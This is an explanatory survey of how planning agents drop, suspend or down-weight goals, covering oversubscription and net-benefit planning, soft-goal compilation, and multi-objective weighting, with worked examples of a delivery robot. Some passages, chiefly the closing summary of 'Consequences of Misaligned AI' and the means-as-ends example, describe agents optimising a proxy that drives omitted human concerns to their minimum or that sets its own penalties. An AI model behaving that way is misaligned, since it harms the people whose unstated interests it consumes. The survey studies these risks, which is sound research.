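# How planning agents remove, suppress and down-weight goals, and what this does to their actions

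## Goals, values and costs in a planning agent

A planning agent compares possible courses of action by their predicted results and carries out the one it rates best. It might, for example, route delivery trucks or order a Mars rover's experiments. Most planning agents have several goals at once, and often an agent cannot reach them all, or reaching them all would cost more than they are worth. It then has to drop some goals, give some less weight, or set some aside temporarily. Each of these operations changes what the agent does about its other goals as well as the one in question.

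Planning researchers write about oversubscription (having more goals than the resources allow), partial satisfaction, and dropping or suspending goals. "Goal pruning" is a convenient name for some of this, but it is not a standard term.

### What goes in and what comes out

A planner takes in a starting state, a list of actions and a set of goals. *Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, 2012) defines a state in classical planning as the set of facts that hold at a moment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it adds or deletes. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from the starting state, and it succeeds if every goal holds at the end. Many planners search forward for a plan. They apply the available actions to the starting state, then to the states that result, and use an estimate of the remaining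 distance to the goals to decide which state to extend next. The planner returns a plan, or a failure if no sequence reaches all the goals.

A robot at a depot has three errands, A, B and C, and must return to the depot afterwards. A lies in one direction, and B and C lie close together in the opposite direction. Driving uses energy. Given the goal "A, B and C done, robot at the depot", a classical planner returns a route that does everything, or no route at all if the battery is insufficient. Smith encountered this problem at NASA's Ames Research Center and describes it in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*. Scientists want a Mars rover to visit many more rocks than its time and energy permit, and most planning systems of the day failed unless they could achieve every goal.

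### From all-or-nothing goals to weighted ones

For years, most planners treated reaching the goal as the only measure of success. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) reviewed the proceedings of three planning conferences held between 1992 and 1996. They found 67 papers that reported a planning algorithm and made clear what counted as success. In 55 of them, success meant only reaching the goal.

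Critics of all-or-nothing goals complained that they leave out much of what people mean when they assign a task. Someone who asks for three books from the library still wants two if the third is out on loan. Someone who asks for a delivery by noon would rather have it slightly late than not at all. Fuel costs money, so the cheaper of two successful plans is better. With an all-or-nothing goal, a near miss counts the same as a total failure, only the final state matters, and all plans that reach the goal rank equally.

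Haddawy and Hanks also described this limitation precisely. When the results of actions are uncertain, a planner with only a goal picks the plan most likely to end with the goal achieved. A decision-theoretic planner instead assigns a number, the utility, to every possible course of events and picks the plan with the highest expected utility (the average utility, weighted by probability). The two planners rank all plans the same way only if utility takes two values, a high one for every course of events that ends with the goal achieved and a low one for all the rest. A goal by itself is therefore already a utility function, but a very crude one.

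The reason not to allow arbitrary utility functions is that goals help the planner find plans. A planner can match the goal "book on desk" against the effects of its actions, find that carrying the book to the desk achieves it, and build the plan backwards from there. If the utility function is a black box, the planner can only construct two complete plans, score both, discard the worse one and try again.

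The model that Haddawy and Hanks proposed sits in between. The agent keeps $n$ separate goals, each with its own utility function $U_{G_i}$, which can register partial success, and adds one function $U_R$ for whatever the plan uses up or gains on the way, such as fuel, time or money. In the simplest version these add up:

$$U(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i\,U_{G_i}(c) + k_r\,U_R(c)$$

Here $c$ is a complete course of events and the $k$'s are weights. The ratio of two goal weights determines how much of one goal the agent will give up for more of the other, and the ratio of a goal weight to $k_r$ determines how much it will spend on that goal.

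Adding up the values of goals assumes that the worth of each doesn't depend on whether the others are achieved, and this can fail. A truck that is fuelled but not loaded by 7 a.m. is worth little, and so is one that is loaded but has no fuel. Haddawy and Hanks would treat that pair as a single goal with two parts. Two goals can also obstruct each other without breaking the assumption. If the only road to the depot is muddy and there is nowhere to wash at the other end, "truck at the depot" and "truck clean" may be impossible together, yet each may still be worth the same whatever happens to the other. In Benton's later terms, goals have a value dependency (he writes "utility dependency") when the worth of one depends on whether the agent achieves another, and a cost dependency when reaching them together costs more or less than reaching them separately.

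*Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) defines an agent's goal as a condition that makes outcomes at least as good for the agent as otherwise identical outcomes without it. Because the definition compares only outcomes that are otherwise identical, achieving a goal can still leave the agent worse off overall. For example, a monkey that wants bananas may end up worse off with them than without them if it slips on a peel along the way. A list of goals without strengths also does not settle what to do when two of them compete.

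Wellman and Doyle also pointed out that in planning systems, a goal marks a state as desirable, and adopting the goal commits the agent, to some degree, to pursuing that state. Values and weights capture only the desirability. Commitment here means a disposition to keep pursuing an adopted goal without reconsidering it at every step, and agents with the same values can differ in how committed they are.

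### Net benefit

A popular simplification gives each goal one fixed number and drops partial success within a goal. A hard goal is a goal that every acceptable plan must achieve. A soft goal adds a stated value to a plan if the plan achieves it, but the plan may leave it out. That number is the goal value, or weight. The definition is still in use: *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (2026) defines a soft goal as any fact with a utility above zero. The net benefit of a plan $\pi$ is the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions:

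$$\text{net benefit}(\pi) = \sum_{g \in G_\pi} v(g) \;-\; \sum_{a \in \pi} c(a)$$

where $G_\pi$ is the set of soft goals that $\pi$ achieves, $v(g)$ is the value of goal $g$ and $c(a)$ the cost of action $a$. The planner looks for the plan that makes this as large as possible. Benton, Do and Kambhampati (2008), in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, use the same formula for problems in which every goal is soft. It amounts to the additive model of Haddawy and Hanks with every goal either fully achieved or not at all, and with resource utility falling in a straight line as costs rise.

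Returning to the depot is a hard goal for the robot, and the errands are soft goals. Errand A is worth 10, B is worth 6 and C is worth 4, in the same units as the energy the robot uses.

| Errands done | Total value | Cheapest round trip | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| C | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| A and B | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| A and C | 14 | 13 | 1 |
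| B and C | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The robot does all three. B and C each have a negative net benefit alone but a positive one as a pair, because one drive of 8 serves both, whereas separate drives would total 13. Starting from A alone, adding B lowers the net benefit to 2 and adding C lowers it to 1; only adding both at once raises it. The values simply add, so this interaction comes entirely from the travel costs and not from a value dependency.

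Smith's rover has the same structure. On its own, sampling the first rock takes 7 units of energy, photographing it takes 5, and photographing the second rock takes 5. With 8 units, the rover can either do both tasks at the first rock or take both photographs, because each pair needs only one drive to the first rock. Adding up the separate figures would wrongly suggest that it can do only one task.

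Sharing a route can also work against a goal. In an example from Benton and colleagues, a truck carries three packages and four towns want one each. Delivering to the nearest town is worth 50 and driving there costs 40, so the trip would be worthwhile on its own. But the best plan skips that town and serves the other three.

Doing nothing, the first row of the table, has zero cost. Keyder and Geffner (2009) observe in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* that the best plan for an agent without hard goals therefore never scores below zero. The same is true of the robot, even though it has one hard goal, because it is already where that goal requires it to be. If B were made a hard goal and A and C were removed, the robot would have to make a trip with a score of −1.

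Keyder and Geffner also showed how to restate the problem without soft goals. Each soft goal becomes a dummy hard goal that the planner can satisfy in one of two ways after the real plan ends. A "collect" action has zero cost but requires that the plan achieved the soft goal. A "forgo" action is available if the plan did not achieve it, and its cost, called the forgo price, equals the goal's value. The robot then minimises the sum of driving costs and forgo prices, which is 15 for doing everything, 17 for doing only A (7 for the drive and 10 for the two skipped errands), and 20 for staying at the depot. The ranking is unchanged because each total is 20 minus the plan's net benefit.

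All this assumes that value and cost share a scale, but sometimes they do not, and the agent only has a budget. Benton and colleagues credit Smith with the term oversubscription planning, and distinguish it from partial satisfaction planning by emphasis. In oversubscription, the agent cannot achieve every goal, whereas in partial satisfaction it may be able to and still do better by leaving some out. If the robot has a battery of 10 units, it can do A, or both B and C, but it cannot combine A with either of the others. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes such cases using minimal correction sets, which are sets of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, with no goal removed unnecessarily. The robot has two such sets, {A} and {B, C}. If only total value within the budget counts, they tie, since removing either set leaves errands worth 10. Net benefit would favour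 doing A, by 3 to 2.

### Four operations that can look the same

Goal removal, or pruning, takes a goal out of the set that the planner tries to achieve. The optimisation may do this, as with the truck and the nearest town, or a designer may remove the goal before planning begins. If the designer removes C from the robot's list, the best plan is to achieve A alone, with a net benefit of 3, because achieving both A and B has a net benefit of only 2. The robot therefore stops pursuing B as well, although B is still on its list.

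A goal stays on the list when its value is lowered. If C falls from 4 to 3, the robot still does all three errands, because together they bring a net 4 and A alone brings 3. If C falls to 1, all three bring only 2, so the robot drives to A and back, just as it would if C were removed. But if the cost of driving to B and C fell far enough, C's remaining value of 1 could still help make the trip worthwhile.

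Goal suspension keeps a goal on record while letting it have no influence on action for a time. Khan and Lespérance, in *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, treat conflicts this way: a lower-priority goal that clashes with others becomes inactive, and the agent does not drop it for good. Suspend C for the morning and the robot does A alone. Reinstate C in the afternoon, with B still undone, and the trip to both costs 8 and brings 10, so the robot sets out again and ends the day with a total of 5. Had its operator removed C for good, it would have stayed at the depot after lunch, because B alone loses 1. (In this example the delay itself costs nothing. A deadline on B or C would change that.)

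The fourth operation changes how the agent reaches its goals, but not the goals or their values. When Smith's rover cannot drive straight to the third rock, it takes the route through the second, which costs 8, rather than the route through the first, which costs 9. But a change in costs can also change which goals the agent pursues. If a landslide raises the cost of the trip to B and C from 8 to 11, all three errands together cost 18 and bring a net benefit of 2, so the robot again does only A.

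Removing C, cutting its value to 1, suspending it and losing a road all produce the same trip that morning, so someone who watches the robot drive to A and straight back cannot tell which happened. They would have to look at the stored goals and values, or change the circumstances and see whether the robot goes back for B and C.

### Pruning goals and pruning a search tree

Planning researchers mostly use "pruning" to mean that a planner stops extending a partial plan that cannot lead to the best result. Haddawy and Hanks describe a planner, DRIPS, that had to choose among 41 possible plans for getting four tons of tomatoes from a farm to a warehouse by a soft deadline. DRIPS grouped similar plans, computed upper and lower bounds on each group's expected utility, and discarded any group whose upper bound fell below another group's lower bound. It worked out the expected utility of only 12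 plans and still returned the best one.

The value of the tomatoes stayed the same throughout that search. Pruning with sound bounds saves time without changing which plan is best, but goal pruning does change which plan is best. Once C is removed from the list, the planner cannot find the robot's plan worth 5, however long it searches.

The separation is less clean in some real planners. Benton's heuristics estimate the worth of each state by working out which goals seem worth pursuing from there and ignoring the rest. A goal ignored in one state may count again in the next, so it is not fully removed. But some of these estimates can be too low, and the planner may then discard a state that could have led to a better plan. It also loses any goal that only the better plan would have achieved, without ever comparing that goal's value with its true cost.

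## Removing goals from a plan

A planner that leaves goals out has to choose a set of goals and find a plan for that set. To choose the set, it needs some idea of the plan, because a set's worth depends on the most efficient plan that achieves it. With three errands, the robot's planner can work out the most efficient trip for each of the eight possible sets and compare them, but thirty errands would give more than a billion sets.

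### Cost as a limit and cost as a price

In oversubscription planning, the agent has a budget $b$ and looks for the plan that achieves the most value without exceeding it:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{g \in G_\pi} v(g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{a \in \pi} c(a) \le b$$

When a planner has a fixed budget, cost only rules out plans that exceed it, unlike in net-benefit planning, where a lower cost also makes a plan better. A robot with an energy budget therefore gains nothing by ending the day with energy to spare.

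If the robot simply wants the most value from its battery, the size of the battery determines its errands as follows.

| Battery | Best errands | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | C | 4 |
| 7 | A | 10 |
| 8 to 12 | A, or B and C | 10 |
| 13 | A and C | 14 |
| 14 | A and B | 16 |
| 15 or more | A, B and C | 20 |

The best set includes errand C with a battery of 6, excludes it with 7, includes it with 13 and excludes it again with 14. So there is no fixed order in which the robot should give up errands as its energy falls, and a bigger battery can be a reason to skip C. A robot that maximised net benefit under the same limits would do only errand A with any battery from 7 to 14, and all three errands with 15 or more.

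### Why goals have to be judged as sets

When the robot maximises net benefit, deleting C, its least valuable errand, makes it abandon B too, since B pays only when it shares the trip with C. An operator who shortens the list this way removes an errand worth 4 and leaves errands worth 10 undone. (A robot with a budget of 15 and no other concern for energy would still do B after the deletion, since A and B together cost 14.)

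The operator might prefer a rule of dropping any goal that costs more to achieve alone than it is worth. B and C both fail this test, so the robot drives only to A, and its net benefit is 2 units lower than it would have been with no rule. The rule can also keep a goal that should be dropped. In Benton and colleagues' delivery problem, the nearest town passes the test, but the best plan skips it.

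The rule is exactly right for some problems. In *Oversubscription Planning*, Aghighi and Jonsson (2014) proved that net-benefit planning is easy when no action has a precondition and every action has only one effect. The planner finds the lowest-cost action for each goal and takes it if it costs less than the goal is worth. This works because no action can help or hinder a second goal.

If actions may have two effects, choosing the goals becomes NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Aghighi and Jonsson prove this using a well-known puzzle about networks, which can be pictured as junctions joined by roads. An agent wants every road watched and every junction empty, but to watch a road it must post a guard at the junction at one end. Each road counts as two goals and each junction as one, so giving up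 an empty junction to watch an unwatched road always gains more goals than it loses. To achieve as many goals as possible, the agent must therefore watch all the roads from the fewest junctions, and finding that smallest set of junctions is the NP-complete puzzle.

Each goal in this problem is trivial to achieve on its own, since the agent can watch any road in one step and the junctions start out empty. It's also easy to check whether all the goals can be achieved together. The only hard part is deciding which goals to give up, so a planner has to evaluate goals as sets unless it knows that they don't interact.

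### How hard the two problems are

In general, oversubscription planning and net-benefit planning are both PSPACE-complete, as classical planning is. This means they are among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Allowing a planner to leave goals out therefore doesn't change the complexity class of planning in general.

Net-benefit planning and planning with a budget differ in difficulty even in very simple tasks. *In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, by Katz and Mirkis, considers tasks in which each goal is like a switch that can be turned on or off without affecting the others. For net benefit, the planner can decide about each switch separately, as in Aghighi and Jonsson's easy case. With a budget, it can't, because whatever the agent spends on one switch is no longer available for the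 rest. The task is then the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit, and it is NP-complete.

It is only weakly NP-complete, though. If the budget is a whole number, the planner can find the best value for a budget of 1, then 2, and so on up to the real budget, building each answer from earlier ones. This takes a reasonable amount of time unless the budget is very large. The two problems also still differ in difficulty when all the goals depend on one shared item with two states, such as a gate that is open or shut. With three states, both problems become hard even when the numbers are small.

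Choosing among unrelated goals can be hard for an agent with a budget, but not for one that weighs value against cost. This result is about finding the best plan, so it doesn't imply that oversubscription planners are always slower in practice.

### Turning every omission into a payment

Keyder and Geffner's "collect" and "forgo" actions let a planner that doesn't support soft goals make this choice. The planner must either collect or forgo each errand, and can do so only once. A free action called "end" divides the plan into two phases. The robot can drive and do errands in the first phase, but the planner can only collect and forgo in the second, and no action leads back to the first.

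Without the phases, a planner could deliver a parcel, get credit for the delivery, and then move the parcel away to achieve another goal.

The cost of a compiled plan $\pi'$ is the cost of the original plan $\pi$ plus the value of everything it left out:

$$c(\pi') = c(\pi) + \sum_{g \notin G_\pi} v(g) = \sum_{g} v(g) - \text{net benefit}(\pi)$$

The sum over all goals is the same for every plan, which is why the ranking by net benefit survives. For the robot, the totals are:

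| Errands done | Driving | Forgo prices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| A | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| A and B | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| B and C | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| A and C | 13 | 6 | 19 |
| none | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| C | 6 | 16 | 22 |

The planner never chooses a set of goals as a separate step. It weighs driving against the penalties for skipping goals, and skips the goals whose penalties add less to the total than the driving would. Deleting C removes its penalty of 4, so the total is now 13 for A alone, 14 for A and B, and 16 for staying at the depot. Setting C's penalty to zero would have the same effect, which matters if an agent can set its own penalties.

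The restatement also covers goals that an agent can achieve to different degrees. In Katz and Mirkis's version, the penalty is the difference between the highest possible value and the value the agent obtained. If a delivery is worth 10 at noon and 6 in the evening, an evening delivery has a penalty of 4.

Keyder and Geffner tested the method on problems from the International Planning Competition, where researchers run their planners on common tasks. Among planners that guarantee an optimal plan, the strongest net-benefit entry solved 71 of 180 problems from the 2008 contest. A version of the planner HSP that only minimises cost solved 78 of the same problems after compilation. HSP's net-benefit version had solved only 49, partly because it worked through roughly every subset of goals in turn. The difference was larger among planners without that guarantee. LAMA, a cost-minimising planner,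 found the best plan or tied for it on 97 of 110 compiled problems, while the best of the dedicated soft-goal planners did so on 34.

Benton and colleagues had reported the opposite result: their net-benefit planner did better than a cost-minimising version of it run on compiled problems. Keyder and Geffner blamed the second planner's cost estimates, which led it to forgo every soft goal. They also pointed out that it hadn't used one of their refinements, which fixes the order in which goals are settled. Without this, the planner may search through six orders for settling three errands, all with the same total cost. The earlier result may therefore reflect weaknesses in the planner more than in the compilation. Benton and colleagues also objected that the compiled problem has more actions and can make it awkward to change goals during the search, for instance when the truck has to pick up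 a delivered package and take it to another town.

The compiled problem may also lose some structure that would help a planner. In *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning*, Aghighi and Bäckström (2015) used a finer analysis, testing whether a problem becomes easier when a chosen quantity is small. They found that net-benefit planning stays NP-hard even when that quantity is fixed, and concluded that it is probably harder than finding a minimum-cost plan, although both are PSPACE-complete. This is compatible with Keyder and Geffner's proof, because compilation adds a step to the plan for every soft goal and adds the value of abandoned goals to the plan's cost, so a quantity that is small in the original problem may not stay small.

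Penalties for skipped goals don't enforce a budget on their own. Katz and Keyder (2022), in *A\* Search and Bound-Sensitive Heuristics for Oversubscription Planning*, build on a reformulation of the problem that uses several cost functions instead of goal values. For the robot, one function could track energy use against the battery's capacity while another adds up the value of the errands it skips.

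### Choosing goals before planning

A planner can also use rough cost estimates to pick a promising set of goals, then plan for only that set. In *Using the Relaxed Plan Heuristic to Select Goals in Oversubscription Planning Problems*, García-Olaya, de la Rosa and Borrajo do this for agents with a budget. Their method estimates the cost of reaching each goal from the start and from states in which the agent has just achieved another goal. The second set of estimates accounts for goal C being close to goal B but far from goal A.

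The estimates come from relaxed plans, which ignore whatever an action undoes, so a robot that drives away from the depot still counts as being there. Relaxed plans are quick to find, but the estimates they give can be far too low. For example, a relaxed plan for "A done, robot at the depot" includes the drive out but omits the drive back.

The method uses these estimates to build sets of goals one goal at a time. At each stage it keeps a limited number of the most valuable sets (five times the number of goals, in the experiments), and it stops when it can't add another goal within the budget. If it kept only one set, an early choice could prevent it from finding a better one. García-Olaya and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Sanchez-Nigenda and Kambhampati, that builds a separate set from each goal and adds goals for as long as the net benefit rises. With exact costs for the robot,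 the set that starts from A stops growing at once, with a net benefit of 3. Adding either of the other errands to the set that starts from B raises its net benefit from −1 to 2, and adding both raises it to 5.

García-Olaya and colleagues tested their method in six domains, with budgets of 25%, 50% and 75% of the cost of a plan that achieved every goal. On each problem, the planner with the most valuable plan scored 1 and the others scored in proportion, so the maximum total for each budget was 304.

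| Method | 25% budget | 50% budget | 75% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most valuable goals first | 148.8 | 199.4 | 227.7 |
| Select goals by estimated cost | 222.7 | 250.8 | 268.6 |
| Keyder and Geffner's restatement | 234.6 | 250.8 | 250.9 |

Choosing goals by value alone did worst at every budget. Selection by estimated cost beat the restatement in 20 of the 36 combinations of problem set and budget, and lost in the other 16. It was also usually faster. At the 75% budget, with all goals of equal value, it needed a total of 4,978 seconds to reach its best plans, compared with 22,118 for the restatement. But the restatement was designed for net-benefit problems, and García-Olaya and colleagues had to adapt it to a budget that its cost estimates ignored, so these scores are weaker evidence of how it would perform on the problems it was designed for.

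Benton and colleagues argued against choosing goals before planning. They noted that the choice can be as hard as the planning itself, that the planner can no longer guarantee finding the best plan, and that the chosen goals may be impossible to achieve together. In their example, a truck has three packages for four towns, so a planner that selects all four deliveries and treats them as hard goals will fail.

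When planning fails, García-Olaya and colleagues drop the least valuable goal and try again, which brings back the problem of judging each goal separately. Suppose the robot has 13 units of battery, and the estimates of battery use are so low that the method selects all three errands. No plan can complete all three, so the method drops C. A and B together need 14 units, so it drops B too, and the robot does only A, for a value of 10. It could have done A and C for a value of 14.

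*Strategies to Improve Goal Selection in Satisficing Oversubscription Planning* (García Olaya, Riddle and Barley, 2025) reports that relaxed plans often underestimate costs and leave the planner with more goals than it can achieve. Calculating all the estimates can also take so long that the planner makes no useful selection. Basing the estimates on real plans made the first plan found more valuable, but the advantage shrank as the planner had more time to improve its plans.

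### Telling a user what has to give way

All these methods need a value for every goal, and people often can't supply one. A scientist may know she wants both a soil sample and a photograph without knowing what value to give each. *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations*, by Eifler, Fišer and colleagues, describes a method that doesn't use values. The user chooses which goals to enforce, the planner proposes a plan, and the user can ask why the plan omits a certain goal. The planner then lists the goals the user would have to give up to include that one.

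The answers come from minimal unsolvable goal subsets, which are sets of soft goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable. With a battery of 10, the robot has two, {A, B} and {A, C}. No plan can achieve {A, B, C} either, but it isn't minimal because it contains these smaller conflicts. The minimal correction sets, {A} and {B, C}, are the counterpart of these subsets, because removing either one takes at least one goal out of every conflict.

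Suppose the plan is to do B and C, and the user asks why not A. The program looks for conflicts that contain only A and goals in the plan, and finds {A, B} and {A, C}. Removing A leaves {B} and {C}. At least one goal from each remaining set has to be dropped, so adding A would mean giving up both B and C. With a battery of 14, the only conflict is {A, B, C}. If the plan is then to do A and B and the user asks why not C, removing C leaves {A, B}, so the user can add C by giving up either A or B.

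Finding every conflict takes an exhaustive search, which Eifler and colleagues say is feasible only for relatively small tasks. For larger ones, they start from a learned policy (a rule, trained on similar tasks, for picking the next action) and search only plans that stay close to it. The program may then report a conflict that a plan further from the policy would avoid, but it never reports an impossible combination as possible. In one of their examples, goals 1, 2 and 3 cannot all be achieved together, but any two can. If the search is limited to the plan that follows the policy exactly, goal 1 appears unachievable. If the search allows one departure from the policy, goal 1 appears to conflict only with goal 2, which is still wrong but closer to the true conflict among all three.

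Eifler (2025), in *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, tested such explanations with 100 crowdworkers in each of three planning domains. People given the explanations were better at identifying trade-offs than people who weren't. Eifler also explains why two goals conflict by finding the smallest change that would end the conflict. In her Mars rover example, the rover can't deliver both a rock sample and a photograph of the ice with 8 units of energy, but it can with 9 if the scientists forgo several other samples and images. For the robot, A and C become compatible at 13 units and A and B at 14. Knowing this, an operator may decide to buy a bigger battery instead of dropping an errand.

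### Replacing a goal instead of dropping it

So far the planner has chosen from a list of goals that somebody wrote in advance. In *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) consider this the main limitation of the oversubscription approach to changing goals. They survey work in which a planner reasons about what would happen if the task had different actions, a different starting point or different goals.

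One example is a truck that has to deliver two packages and has used more fuel than expected. An oversubscription planner could drop one delivery. But the truck might instead unload both packages at a place on the way, a reasonable compromise even though nobody listed that place as a destination.

In 2023, Pozanco and colleagues proposed a method for generating such goals while the agent is carrying out its plan. It scores each candidate goal on its distance from the original goal, its consistency with the actions already taken, and the cost of a plan to reach it. The weights on these three terms determine which goal the agent adopts. The truck will use more fuel to get the packages near their destinations if closeness to the original goal has the most weight, and will unload them sooner if cost does. Removing a goal leaves the others unchanged, but this method can give the agent a goal that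 its user never stated, so the new goal's value to the user depends heavily on whether the measure of distance matches what the user cares about. For example, leaving a package at a depot ten miles from the customer may be nearly as good as delivering it to the door, or it may be useless to the customer.

The survey found few systems that can combine changes of different kinds, and most offer no way to compare them. The truck's planner may be able to search for a substitute destination, or work out which new road would let the truck make both deliveries with the resources it has, but it usually can't determine which change would be better.

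## Lowering the weight of a goal

When an operator gradually lowers a goal's weight, the agent usually keeps the same plan for a while and then switches to a different one, rather than steadily reducing the effort it puts into that goal.

### Where the choice switches

Suppose that $w$ is the weight of one goal and that everything else stays fixed. The score of a plan $\pi$ is then

$$\text{score}_\pi(w) = w\,q(\pi) + r(\pi)$$

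where $q(\pi)$ is how much of the goal the plan achieves and $r(\pi)$ is the value of its other goals minus its costs. Neither depends on the weight, so each plan's score is a straight line in $w$. If the goal can only be achieved or missed, the slope of the line is 1 for plans that achieve it and 0 for the rest.

Let $w$ be the value the robot places on errand C. Doing all three errands scores $w + 1$, while doing only A scores 3 regardless of $w$. The two scores are equal at $w = 2$, and no other plan beats both. Lowering $w$ from 4 therefore doesn't change what the robot does until $w$ falls below 2, when the robot drops both B and C.

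The best available net benefit falls gradually from 5 to 3 and stays there, with no jump at that point. But the robot's energy use drops from 15 to 7. An operator who monitored only the net benefit would not notice the switch.

The operator needs to know C's value precisely only if it is close to 2. Setting the value to 1.9 when C is really worth 2.1 changes the whole trip but loses only 0.1 of net benefit. If C is really worth 4, the same setting loses 2.

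Lowering a goal's weight never makes the agent achieve more of that goal, because the plans that achieve the most of it lose the most score. It can make the agent achieve more or less of other goals. For example, when the robot has a battery of 10 units and only total value counts, A ties with B and C together. Any cut in C's value then makes the robot do A instead of B and C, even though the values of A and B haven't changed.

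A small misplaced weight can also completely change what an agent does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either reach a final goal with a large reward, $M$, or stay at a stepping stone that is useful only as a means. If its designers mistakenly give the stepping stone a reward of $M/20$, the agent stays there permanently. Pursuing the final goal earns $M$ but also means spending a very long time in an ordinary state, so the agent's average reward is higher if it stays at the stepping stone.

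### Scaling every value at once

Multiplying all the goal values by the same number preserves their ratios, so it may look harmless. It is harmless if the operator multiplies the costs by that number too, because every plan's net benefit then changes by the same factor. With costs fixed, the robot's choice changes:

| Factor | Net benefit of A, B and C | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of staying | Choice |
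|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | A, B and C |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| 0.6 | −3 | −1 | 0 | stay at the depot |

The switches occur at 0.8 and 0.7. Raising the price of energy by a third would have the same effect as multiplying the values by 0.75, because only the ratio of value to cost matters.

This kind of change is easy to make by accident. An operator might rescale the errands' values to add up to 10 instead of 20, to make them easier to read, and the robot would never leave the depot. A robot that only has to stay within an energy budget doesn't have this problem, because rescaling doesn't change the ranking of plans by total value.

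### Compromises that weights cannot select

Some plans are never chosen, whatever weights the operator sets. Suppose an agent has three plans for a night delivery and scores each for speed and quietness. The fast plan scores (10, 0), the moderate plan (4, 4) and the quiet plan (0, 10). If speed has weight $w$ and quietness has weight $1 - w$, the fast plan's weighted sum is $10w$, the moderate plan's is 4 and the quiet plan's is $10(1-w)$. Either $w$ or $1 - w$ is at least 0.5, so the fast plan or the quiet plan always scores at least 5, and the agent never chooses the moderate plan.

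The moderate plan is still Pareto optimal, meaning no available plan does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. If it had scored (6, 6), the agent would have chosen it for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) explains geometrically why weighted sums never select such plans. On a graph of the two objectives, points with equal weighted sums form a straight line. As the sum increases, the line moves outwards and touches the extremes last, after passing any plan in a dent between them.

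The limit applies to an agent that must settle on one fixed plan. If it can toss a coin each night to choose between the fast plan and the quiet plan, it averages (5, 5), which beats the moderate plan on both objectives. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a general version of this fact to defend weighted sums. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn reward. In a standard setting, the average results the agent can obtain form a shape without dents, so every point on the shape's outer edge is optimal under some set of weights. But an average of (5, 5) may not satisfy the neighbours, who are still woken every other night. Weights also can't single out the coin toss, because at equal weights the fast plan, the quiet plan and every mixture of them score 5.

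One remedy is to set a threshold. If the agent must score at least 3 on each objective, only the moderate plan qualifies. If it must score at least 5, no plan qualifies, so the operator needs some knowledge of what is achievable to set the threshold. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by measuring from the best available result. The agent keeps the options within a set tolerance of the best on the first objective, then picks among them by the second. With a tolerance of 6 on speed, the fast and moderate plans remain, and the agent picks the moderate plan because it is quieter. With a tolerance of 5, only the fast plan remains. Using a large tolerance to find compromises differs from the use Skalse and colleagues intended, which was to set a small tolerance so that the first objective keeps nearly strict priority.

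Some learning methods enforce a threshold on an objective by raising its weight whenever the agent falls short. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* notes that one such method is a weighted sum with changing weights. With the three fixed delivery plans, changing the weights would only make the agent switch between the fast and quiet plans.

The operator can also replace the weighted sum with a non-linear score. Multiplying the two objectives gives the moderate plan 16 and the others 0. Tchebycheff scoring measures how far each plan falls short of an ideal point that has the best result on every objective, here (10, 10). It picks the plan whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the moderate plan wins because it falls short by 6 on each objective, while each of the others falls short by 10 on one. It wins whenever the weight on speed is between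 0.375 and 0.625.

A learning agent usually doesn't know the ideal point, so *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems in which agents allocate resources, uses an estimate that moves as the agent learns. Of the methods tried there, a smoothed version of Tchebycheff scoring was the most robust on problems with large dents. A poor estimate can still make the agent miss a compromise. If the agent believes that 4 is the best possible score for quietness, the fast plan's largest shortfall appears to be only 4, so the fast plan beats the moderate one.

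A third approach is to compute all the Pareto-optimal plans and let a person choose. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared this with weighting on a version of Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine must trade off a treasure's value against the time needed to reach it. Eleven settings of the weights missed many of the good trade-offs. Pareto Q-learning, which learns the set of Pareto-optimal plans directly, found most of them and settled after 60,000 steps, compared with more than 150,000 for the weighted methods. Tchebycheff scoring can in theory reach every Pareto-optimal plan, but it also did poorly, partly because the agent found some solutions during training and then lost them.

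### Leaving something out of the objective

Setting a goal's weight to zero has the same effect as removing the goal. For the robot, this only means that nobody does the errand. The consequences can be much worse when the omitted goal concerns something that already exists and that the agent can use up.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so increasing one leaves less for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

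Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level there. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without reducing the proxy, and use them to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final. This happens even though the proxy doesn't penalize the omitted attribute, because the attribute uses something the robot can put to other purposes.

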